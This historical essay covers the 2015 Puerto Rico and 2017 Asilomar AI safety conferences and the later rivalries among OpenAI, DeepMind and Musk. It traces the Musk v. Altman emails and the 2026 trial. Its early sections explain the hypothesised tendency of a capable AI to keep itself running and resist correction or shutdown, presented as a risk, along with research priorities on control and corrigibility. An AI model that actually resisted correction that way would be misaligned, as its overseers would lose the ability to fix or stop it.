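# The Puerto Rico and Asilomar AI Conferences (2015 and 2017) and Their Influence on AI Lab Leaders

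## Why did AI safety advocates invite lab founders to Puerto Rico in 2015?

The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 and the Asilomar conference of January 2017 were private meetings about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, organised both. It invited founders and executives of companies building advanced AI, and people who feared that such systems could one day escape human control. The subject that brought them together was AI safety, which is research and policy meant to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. The Puerto Rico meeting led to an open letter and a programme of research grants. The Asilomar meeting produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements about how AI should develop, whose signatories include Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever. All four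 have since led competing AI organisations, so people still argue over whether knowing each other and signing the same principles changed how they behaved.

### The field in 2014

The arguments of 2014 concerned two kinds of system that nobody had built. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people at nearly everything. The British mathematician Irving Good connected the two ideas in a 1965 passage that Tegmark (2017) quotes at the start of *Life 3.0*. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat every human at intellectual work could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people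 ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Most of the worry concerns that proviso, and it does not assume that the machine is malicious. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) explains the reasoning. A system that picks whichever actions best complete its task will tend to keep itself running, since it cannot complete the task while switched off. It will also tend to gather information and freedom of action, which help with almost any task. A machine with a harmless goal could therefore resist correction. The argument came from earlier papers by the researcher Steve Omohundro and by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford.

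Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in mid-2014, gave these ideas an audience. Reviewing it in *Futures*, Brundage (2015) noted that earlier writing on long-term AI risk had mostly appeared in conference papers, sprawling edited volumes and books by journalists, and judged Bostrom's treatment markedly clearer and more rigorous. When the book appeared, fewer than five people worked on the problem full-time, according to *An Astounding Year* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make very capable systems pursue the goals people intend.

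In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a newspaper article warning about AI, part of which Wei copied into the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously*. They wrote that if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, nobody would just promise to leave the lights on, yet people were treating AI more or less that way. They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside four small nonprofits, one of which was FLI, which Tegmark was still preparing to launch. Musk went further that October. Fortune (2014) reported that he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon" and called for an international regulatory framework. He had already compared AI to nuclear weapons on Twitter.

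Many AI researchers disliked this intensely. Neither Hawking nor Musk worked in the field, yet reporters quoted them far more readily than people who did. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained that the pair had become "the collective voice of AI panic". Researchers also had a technical objection. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the magazine that people new to the subject confuse what is possible in principle with what anyone can carry out. The difficulty of many computing problems grows exponentially with their size, so adding hardware helps surprisingly little, and a machine set to improve itself might run into the same limit. Others were ruder. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke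 of a "Frankenstein complex", another leading researcher likened the danger to overpopulation on Mars, and Jaron Lanier of Microsoft said the dispute was really about religion. The profile appeared ten months after the Puerto Rico meeting, so the meeting had not ended the scorn. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) still described the effect of Bostrom's book as outsize and, in some people's view, fear-mongering.

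Meanwhile, companies had made speech recognition and computer vision work well enough to sell by using deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. According to WIRED's *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015), Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were hiring AI researchers at an unprecedented rate. In January 2014 Google had bought DeepMind for $400 million. DeepMind was a London company of about 50 people, founded by Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. By WIRED's reckoning, the purchase gave Google the largest available pool of deep learning talent in the world. OpenAI was not founded until the end of 2015. Anyone who wanted to talk to the people most likely to build AGI therefore had only a few to contact.

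Some of the people worried about AI already knew Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had become an AI safety advocate, introduced himself to Hassabis after a conference talk in 2011 and later invested in DeepMind. Musk met Hassabis at another conference in 2012 and invited him to his rocket factory, according to TIME's *The control key* (2023). Musk explained there that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid ended civilisation on Earth, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. The later account of outsiders alerting complacent AI developers to the danger therefore does not fit DeepMind.

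### How FLI began

According to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, FLI began in April 2014, when 33 people met at Tegmark's home to discuss technologies that might threaten human survival and decided to form an institute without paid staff. Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became its president. His co-founders were Tallinn; the physicist Anthony Aguirre; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher in developmental psychology.

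The launch followed at MIT on 24 May, with a panel that included Wilczek and the economist Andrew McAfee (Future of Life Institute, 2014). AI was only part of the plan. The mission statement in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, refers to safeguarding life and to "positive ways for humanity to steer its own course" among new technologies in general. Tallinn had also helped found CSER, which became a partner in the Puerto Rico conference. In January 2015, the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) still described FLI as a volunteer organisation.

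According to Popular Science, the volunteers began planning the Puerto Rico meeting at least six months ahead, which means no later than early July 2014, some six weeks after the launch. Tegmark explained his motivation in a podcast interview, *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution led him to work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022). He recalled a New Year's promise to his wife that he would stop complaining about anything he was not prepared to work on. He had been complaining that nobody took AI safety seriously, so he had to do something about it. He dates the promise to 1 January 2015, but that cannot be right, because FLI was by then seven months old and the guests were due in San Juan the next day; 1 January 2014 would fit.

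The organisers thought they still had time. CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre that published the English partners' account of the meeting, wrote that human-level AI was still decades or possibly centuries away, and that people would need all of that time to prepare. Tegmark said in 2022 that he had hoped AGI would be harder to achieve, giving safety research more time to catch up.

### What a meeting was supposed to achieve

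The conference's official aim was to identify research directions that would help maximise the benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) wrote that what interested him about AI was what people would do about it, and that the Future of Life Institute was engaging many of the leading researchers to discuss that.

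Professors could have drawn up a research agenda without Google's chief lawyer or the head of SpaceX. In the 2022 interview, Tegmark gave a reason that better explains the guest list. He said that AI safety needed to become more mainstream and that this was "why we did the first Puerto Rico conference".

Becoming mainstream is largely a matter of what game theorists call common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose that half the researchers at a company privately think advanced AI could be dangerous, but each expects colleagues to laugh at the idea. They all keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that nobody else is worried. Gathering them in a room with the co-author of the standard textbook and the founders of DeepMind, all discussing the danger, helps more than persuading them one at a time, because everyone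 there can see that the others take it seriously. A researcher who changes her mind alone still doesn't know what the rest think. FLI did not use the term "common knowledge" in its account of the conference, but Tegmark's stated purpose comes very close to it. So does Krakovna's remark to Popular Science, the week the open letter came out, that FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people". On that view, concern for safety reflects well on the field, and researchers can express it without seeming to accuse anybody.

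A meeting might also build personal trust between rivals. Two companies close to the same breakthrough may each skip precautions because each expects the other to do so. If their leaders know each other, each has better grounds to believe the other's assurances and knows whom to call when something alarming happens. FLI wrote that it was bringing AI builders together "to engage with each other", and that it kept the press out so that discussion could be candid. The further idea that these relationships would later restrain competitors is a reconstruction based partly on hindsight, since the guests were barely rivals in January 2015. DeepMind had no similar competitor except perhaps Vicarious, a much smaller Californian start-up, and Musk and Hassabis were on good terms.

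FLI may also have wanted lab founders to make public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. Someone who signs a promise in front of colleagues, employees and reporters risks their reputation by going back on it, even if no court would enforce it. The risk depends on wording precise enough for an outsider to recognise a breach, and on an audience whose good opinion the signer wants to keep. This motive is entirely inferred, since the organisers announced no such aim for Puerto Rico and the letter that came out of it contains no promise that a signer could break. The idea fits the Asilomar Principles of 2017 much better.

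These ways of influencing people are hard to combine. Secrecy helps trust, since people speak more freely when nobody will repeat their words, but it also prevents outsiders from holding guests to what they said. Common knowledge is also limited to the people in the room unless somebody publishes something afterwards. FLI responded by keeping the conversation private and releasing a letter, most of the slides and a group photograph.

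### The meeting of 2 to 5 January 2015

Tallinn, FLI and CSER paid for the conference, which took place at a hotel in San Juan under the title "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". It was FLI's first conference (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*). The organisers told the press nothing in advance and invited no reporters. They also applied a stricter form of the Chatham House Rule. The ordinary rule lets participants repeat what they heard without revealing who said it, but FLI promised that nobody would share anyone's talk or statements without that person's permission.

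DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, attended as guests and also sat on the eleven-member scientific organising committee. Other members included Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, which owned DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Among the academics were Russell, Selman and Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Neither Bostrom nor anyone from MIRI was on the committee. Apart from Tegmark, hardly any members came from outside computing, so a sceptical professor reading the invitation would have seen the names of senior colleagues.

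The organisers designed the programme for the same reader. It had five three-hour sessions. The first surveyed the themes in talks on law, economics, the path to human-level AI and the long-term future. The other four covered jobs and growth, how and when human-level AI might arrive, the possibility of an intelligence explosion, and legal questions such as who pays when a self-driving car kills someone. The intelligence explosion, the contentious subject, took up a fifth of the formal time. A researcher who thought superintelligence was nonsense could come for the economics and still hear the discussion of it.

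On both full days, the organisers set aside 1:00 to 3:15 pm for "Free play/breakout sessions on the beach". The Sunday banquet was also outdoors by the sea. This informal time may have been FLI's way of building trust, but no public account records what anyone said there.

The two most delicate sessions were held on Sunday 4 January. In the morning, Hassabis, Dileep George of Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University spoke about how to create human-level AI. They were told to leave questions about the goals and ethics of machines until later. The second session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", ran from four to seven, with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk. The panellists included Legg and Shanahan from the organising committee; the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of a technological singularity; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder.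 Yudkowsky had spent years on the margins of the subject and was now on a panel with Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, a widely admired AI company.

According to WIRED, Tallinn told the audience about a lunch at which Hassabis had shown him a program that had learned to play the arcade game *Breakout* with ruthless efficiency. Tallinn admired it as an engineer, but he also felt he was watching "a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin", because nobody had expected the ability before it appeared. Tallinn was an early investor in Hassabis's company, whose founders had helped to organise the event.

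Accounts of the mood differ. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who soon became its director, wrote that he stepped off the plane expecting to argue over whether superintelligent machines posed a serious risk, but found a "rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". He called the conference the turning point for his field. He was writing on the eve of MIRI's summer fundraiser and had good reason to tell donors that their cause was gaining support. Selman, who also attended, told Popular Science days after the meeting that an AI takeover was one angle people could worry about but "not that big of a worry for us". Both statements can be true, because people can agree that challenges lie ahead without agreeing on how large they are. Soares probably saw people become less hostile to the topic more than he saw them change their minds, but that already served much of Tegmark's purpose.

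The caption to the group photograph names 79 people, including Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Musk and Sutskever. Sutskever was then a research scientist at Google, and later that year he and Musk were among the founders of OpenAI, DeepMind's first real rival. The photograph also includes Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in Berkeley and later a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback. At least ten of the 79 worked for Google or DeepMind, including Kent Walker, Google's general counsel.

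Neither the photograph's caption nor the Future of Life Institute's booklet of participants' biographies, *The Future of AI* (2015), lists Sam Altman, who would run OpenAI, or Dario Amodei, who would later co-found the AI company Anthropic. Neither list is complete. The booklet leaves out the writer Sam Harris, who is sitting at the front of the photograph, and FLI declined at the time to give reporters a full list. But their absence from both makes it unlikely that either man attended. Altman hardly needed persuading, since MIRI noted that by that summer he was citing Bostrom's book as readily as Musk and Bill Gates were. But he would have missed any trust that developed there between DeepMind, Musk, some Google researchers and the safety advocates. The booklet lists nobody then working for Facebook, Microsoft or Baidu.

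### The open letter and its research priorities

A letter circulated among the participants, according to one participant's account on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. FLI announced the letter on 11 January. The text, available on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and very mild. The signers wrote that AI research is progressing steadily and that even small improvements are now worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment. They thought the benefits could be huge and might even include ending disease and poverty. They therefore recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", which they explained as meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The letter does not use the word "superintelligence",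 and its strongest warning is a mention of "potential pitfalls".

The substance is in the attached research priorities document, which Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute drafted with comments from Hassabis and many others. It begins with near-term questions: which jobs automation will take first, what governments could do for the people who lose them, who is liable when an autonomous vehicle crashes, and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work and how it would define autonomy. FLI addressed weapons in a separate letter that summer. The document then turns to computer science and divides the problem of trustworthy AI into four parts.

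Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Such a proof always has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour satisfies these requirements". Validity is the study of what can still go wrong, because the assumptions may be false in the real world or the requirements may be badly chosen. The document borrows an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again forever. It meets its specification, but the specification was wrong because the owner wanted a clean floor. Security covers deliberate manipulation by outsiders. Control covers people's ability to intervene once a system is running, which the document phrases as "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

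The long-term half of the document covers the same four areas for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Verification becomes harder when a system can rewrite itself, partly because a result by the logician Kurt Gödel makes it difficult for one formal system to prove that another equally powerful one is reliable. Validity becomes the problem of giving a machine human values that nobody can write down in full. For security, the drafters suggested "containers", closed environments for systems whose behaviour nobody can yet trust. For control, they asked how to design systems that do not resist being shut down, which researchers call corrigible.

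"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" made a modest case for research on superintelligent AI, because many readers would think the work premature. It argued that the chance of building such systems in the foreseeable future only had to be more than negligible to justify the research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Readers could accept this even if they thought Bostrom was wrong. The paper also pointed out that confident denials had a poor record. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. It also quoted a panel of AI researchers that in 2008 and 2009 had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion but had still favoured more research.

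That helps explain who signed. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that more than 70 people had signed by 11 January, including all three founders of DeepMind, both founders of Vicarious, about half a dozen other people at Google, Horvitz, Russell, Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. WIRED counted nine signers from DeepMind within the first week. At the end of the year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, printed the text in its magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). It lists ten authors, six of whom worked for Google, Microsoft or Vicarious. An editor's note added that nearly 7,000 people had signed by then. The signers came to include Sutskever, the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann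 LeCun, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and Etzioni, who spoke of a Frankenstein complex. Etzioni's signature is fair evidence that signing did not require belief in the danger that had brought Tegmark and Tallinn to the subject.

Reporters tended to read more into the letter than it contained. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) said the signers wanted "to prevent dangers to society", and WIRED called the letter a pledge to conduct AI research for good. But the signers recommended research and promised nothing about their own conduct. In neither the letter nor the document did they ask companies to slow down, hold back systems they could not control, share safety findings with competitors or let outsiders inspect their work. They also did not mention competition between laboratories, which would shape the next decade more than any technical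 question on the list. Leaving these matters out probably made it possible to get so many names so quickly. It also suited FLI's stated aim, since safety work could hardly look disreputable when the field's leaders recommended it. Musk gave $10 million for such research within days.

WIRED compared Puerto Rico with the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had agreed on safety standards for their own experiments with recombinant DNA. It called the biologists' result much more concrete. The magazine had to look outside the Puerto Rico conference for a promise about conduct in AI, and cited Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company that had publicly pledged in 2014 not to build autonomous robots for military use.

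## Did the ties made in 2015 survive the founding of OpenAI?

Most of the ties among the founders did not survive. Musk left San Juan in January 2015 on good terms with Hassabis. By December, he and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had launched OpenAI as an alternative to Google and DeepMind. Musk was also offering to call undecided recruits to keep them from going to DeepMind.

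Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business. The emails in the case were written during the events, with no trial in mind, while the testimony was given in 2025 and 2026, with billions of dollars at stake. Even the emails need some care, because each side chose which ones to publicise, and one message from Sutskever is worded slightly differently in the court exhibit and on OpenAI's website.

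### From Altman's proposal to the quarrel with Page

Musk already distrusted Google before the Puerto Rico conference. After Hassabis warned him about AI in 2012, Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work, according to TIME. A few weeks after that conversation, he described the company to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and a friend of more than ten years. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Musk made a profit but lost his stake.

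On 25 May 2015, less than five months after the conference, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the researchers would earn what people earn at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

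A month later Altman sent details. The lab would start with seven to ten people and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people, none of them an AI researcher, would govern it: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. When it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, the five would decide. Altman had also been planning a public letter about regulating AI, and proposed holding it until the lab was under way. Musk replied "Agree on all" that night, 24 June.

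People usually begin this story with the quarrel between Musk and Page. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places it at a three-day party in Napa Valley for Musk's 44th birthday, in July 2015. Sitting by a fire pit after dinner, Page described a future in which people would merge with machines, many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. They also disagreed about whether it would be a loss if machines took over from people. Musk thought it would be, while Page thought it would not necessarily be.

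Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the same argument to 2013. Both dates could be right. Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he used to stay at Page's house and talk with him about AI safety late into the night, so they could easily have had the argument twice. All of this comes from Musk and the party guests, and Page's side is missing.

The date matters because Metz and colleagues present the quarrel as the first of the events that led to OpenAI. In their account, Musk and Page stopped speaking soon after the party, and a few weeks later Musk had the dinner with Altman and several researchers that led to the company. The emails do not fit that order, because Altman had proposed a rival to Google in May and Musk had agreed in June. A quarrel in July therefore cannot have given them the idea. A quarrel in 2013 could have, but then Musk waited two years to act on it, and it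 was Altman who raised the subject. At most, the evidence supports the claim that Page's attitude made Musk readier to say yes.

The dinner took place that summer at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park. Besides Musk and Altman, the guests included Brockman, Sutskever, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, a researcher who later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei. Musk, Sutskever and Christiano had all been in San Juan in January.

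### The safety board at SpaceX

DeepMind's founders had set two conditions for selling their company. Nobody could use its technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI it built. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, according to Metz and colleagues, so they sold to Google.

The board met at SpaceX on 14 August 2015, with Musk, Page and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among those present. It never met again. A former aide told Isaacson that Musk came away thinking the board was worthless. Of the ties made in 2015, the board came closest to being formal, because it was supposed to give outsiders some say in what happened to DeepMind's most powerful systems. DeepMind's founders spent the following years asking Google for stronger guarantees of independence.

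Hassabis came to see the meeting as a betrayal. Sebastian Mallaby describes Hassabis's anger in *The Infinity Machine*, a book about him and DeepMind, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*. DeepMind had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they had listened to its plans and then, in Mallaby's words, "used what they had heard to double-cross him".

The emails support part of this. Musk had accepted Altman's proposal seven weeks before the meeting, so he was hosting the safety board of a company he had already agreed to compete with. It is unclear whether he had told Hassabis. But the dates make it unlikely that OpenAI grew out of anything Musk heard that day. Musk and Hoffman may have left the meeting with a better idea of how far ahead DeepMind was, and perhaps a conviction that Google would provide little of the oversight it had promised.

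### The contest for Sutskever

By November Altman had a fuller plan. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The Puerto Rico letter had not committed its signers to anything so definite. Musk replied to the email describing the plan that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Because of this reply, OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post written to undermine Musk's lawsuit.

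Brockman, who was drafting the announcement, still hoped for good relations with everyone else. He wrote to Musk on 22 November that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group, collaborate widely and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. Musk replied that OpenAI should announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending.

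Sutskever was the most important recruit. He was one of the two students with whom Geoffrey Hinton built the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. More than two years before the Puerto Rico conference, the three auctioned themselves as a group to technology companies. DeepMind dropped out early and Microsoft later, and Google beat Baidu with a bid of $44 million.

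The second contest ended on 11 December 2015, the day of the launch. At 11:30 that morning Altman wrote to Musk that he had "just got word" that DeepMind planned to make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer the next day. He had also heard that DeepMind staff were cornering researchers at NIPS, the field's main annual conference. This was hearsay, and DeepMind's version may differ. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes" and said the matter was his top priority around the clock. At 12:15 Altman confirmed that Sutskever had just given his word. OpenAI announced its launch at 1:30. It then raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each, to $275,000, and asked them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

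Musk later told Isaacson that Page felt betrayed by the hiring of Sutskever and refused to spend time with Musk afterwards. That would put the end of the friendship in December, some months later than Metz and colleagues do. This account also suits Musk, since it suggests he gave up a friend for the sake of safety. The emails do confirm that he recruited hard and in person.

Musk, at least, saw Hassabis as more than an ordinary rival. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if a company with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. He wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months to show that it was serious. He does not seem to have trusted Hassabis to slow down if asked.

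### The same fear inside OpenAI

OpenAI's founders then began to view each other with the same suspicion. By the summer of 2017 they had concluded that they needed far more money than a nonprofit could raise, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. That account serves OpenAI's interests, but Metz and colleagues heard much the same from four people familiar with the events, who said Musk planned to take control of the lab and combine it with Tesla.

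In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk in an email that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, and for the same reason they objected to a structure in which Musk himself could become the dictator. This is Brockman's clearest account of how much Musk worried about Hassabis, and he gave it to Musk directly, years before a lawsuit could have influenced it. He and Sutskever also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement and did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

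In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", according to AIChief's *Google's AI architect lived rent free in Elon Musk's head*. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the lab, pleaded with him to slow Hassabis down and thought a good future very unlikely if nobody did. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes another email in which Musk complained that OpenAI was "not a serious counterweight" to DeepMind and Google and that his colleagues could not see it. He left OpenAI in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, five years later.

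These emails show plenty of alarm about superhuman AI, as the organisers of Puerto Rico had wanted from people in Musk's position. But Musk was worried about Hassabis in particular, and Brockman and Sutskever were worried about both Hassabis and Musk. Each thought the safest course was to deny someone else control. Altman told Metz and colleagues in 2023 that disagreements grow more bitter the closer people are to sharing a goal.

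### What the trial decided

Musk's case came to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He testified that he and the others had created OpenAI as a nonprofit to counter Google, according to a CNBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*. His claim about countering Google agrees with the emails of 2015, although it was Altman who proposed the idea. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015. Nadella was not a neutral witness, since Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest backers, but few people in the field at the time would dispute the point.

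The half about the nonprofit is weaker. Musk told the court that he could have started OpenAI as a business and chose not to. But in November 2015 he had recommended a company with a nonprofit beside it, and in September 2017 he registered a for-profit corporation for OpenAI. Brockman, however, acknowledged on the witness stand that he had helped launch a nonprofit and had agreed with its original promise to benefit humanity, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026). Musk's lawyers had also quoted Brockman's private journal in a court filing. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published before the trial, OpenAI accuses Musk of picking out snippets that read differently in context. Both sides had plainly discussed giving up the nonprofit form by 2017, but they disagree about the terms.

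Musk spent much of his first two days on the stand repeating his fear that AI could kill everyone. On the third day, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cut off the subject as outside the scope of the case, so the trial never examined whether founding OpenAI had made the world safer or more dangerous.

The nine jurors deliberated for two hours on 18 May and found that Musk had sued too late, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day and dismissed Musk's claims, which rested on the $38 million he had put into OpenAI in its first years. The jurors answered only the questions on the verdict form about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), so they made no finding on whether Altman and Brockman had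 broken their word.

Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes a post in which he called the verdict a "calendar technicality". His prospects look poor, because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact and this one also had strong support. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. In June a different judge dismissed a separate suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of inducing an engineer to steal trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

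### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sat on the San Juan panel about an intelligence explosion, thinks the founding of OpenAI did far more harm than ending some friendships. In a 2021 Twitter thread, he wrote that the field had had a "nascent spirit of cooperation" and that the launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He added that nothing else the people involved had done with their lives mattered by comparison.

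Yudkowsky told the story at more length in a podcast interview in early 2023. Musk had attended a conference about the looming risk of AI disaster, and Yudkowsky had thought this might be the moment when powerful people noticed and began to act as though they cared. Instead, he said, the conference led to OpenAI, which he called nearly the worst possible way of doing anything. He did not name the conference, but he placed his disappointment in 2015, and the description fits Puerto Rico.

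Yudkowsky objects to the founders' idea of the danger. They feared that a small group would own AI, so they wanted to spread it widely. Musk had compared building AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky replied that Musk's solution amounted to putting a summoning circle in every household. Yudkowsky thinks it makes little difference who owns a superintelligence while nobody knows how to make one safe. Even if one careful team learned how, its method would probably involve strict limits on how hard the system thinks, and anyone with a copy could remove those limits.

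That describes OpenAI's publicity better than its private thinking. The draft announcement referred to spreading AI technology as broadly as possible. But on 2 January 2016, after someone wrote to Musk that open publication might increase the danger, Sutskever told him that it would make sense to become less open as AGI came closer. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing helped recruitment for the time being. Musk answered "Yup", so two of the founders already regarded openness as temporary three weeks after the launch. The public message may still have done harm, since it was all that outsiders heard.

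Some spirit of cooperation did exist. The people at Puerto Rico had signed a letter together, Musk had paid for research, and DeepMind had let outsiders onto its safety board. The blogger Scott Alexander later wrote that the one thing everyone wanted to avoid in the early 2010s was an AI race, and that the plan had been to let DeepMind take its time. According to *Book review*, Hassabis hoped to gather the best AI developers into a single team, an idea people sometimes likened to a Manhattan Project.

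Altman had used the same comparison in his email of May 2015, for a different team. This kind of cooperation depended on everyone else accepting Hassabis as leader and Google as owner, and Musk had never accepted Google's ownership. Nobody had agreed on who would build what, how fast, or what they would do if two groups came close to AGI at the same time, so OpenAI's launch broke no agreement. It did end a period in which DeepMind had no serious competitor and so little reason to hurry. Some of those who discussed Yudkowsky's thread in 2021 doubted that this period could have lasted another six years anyway, and the history of the Hinton auction supports their doubt.

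There is also little sign that the conference caused the launch. Altman, who made the proposal, was almost certainly not in San Juan, and neither he nor Musk mentioned the meeting in their emails of May and June. Musk had been frightened of AI since 2012 and angry about Google's purchase of DeepMind since 2014. Yudkowsky suggested that Musk chose openness so that his friends would stop calling him a Luddite, but the emails point to fear of Google and Hassabis instead. The conference may still have helped OpenAI in a smaller way, since Musk, Sutskever and Christiano all attended it half a year before the dinner. If they first got to know each other there, the informal hours on the beach did build trust, but among people who later founded or joined a rival to DeepMind.

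A broader form of the charge, that concern about AI helped create the leading labs, is harder to dismiss. In 2021 Alexander Berger, then one of the heads of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, passed on the physicist Michael Nielsen's suggestion that one of the biggest effects of this concern might have been to bring DeepMind and OpenAI into existence. In his view, ambitious people heard that AI would be the most powerful technology in history and decided that they should be the ones to build it. Yudkowsky played a part in this. According to Metz and colleagues, in 2010 he introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor.

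### Would rivals have appeared anyway?

Google would have faced a wealthy competitor in AI research even if Musk and Altman had never met. Facebook had already tried to buy DeepMind and, after failing, built up its own laboratory. In July 2017 OpenAI, which had 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, estimated that Facebook had 15,000 to 20,000 and that Google Brain, Google's other AI group, had about 100,000.

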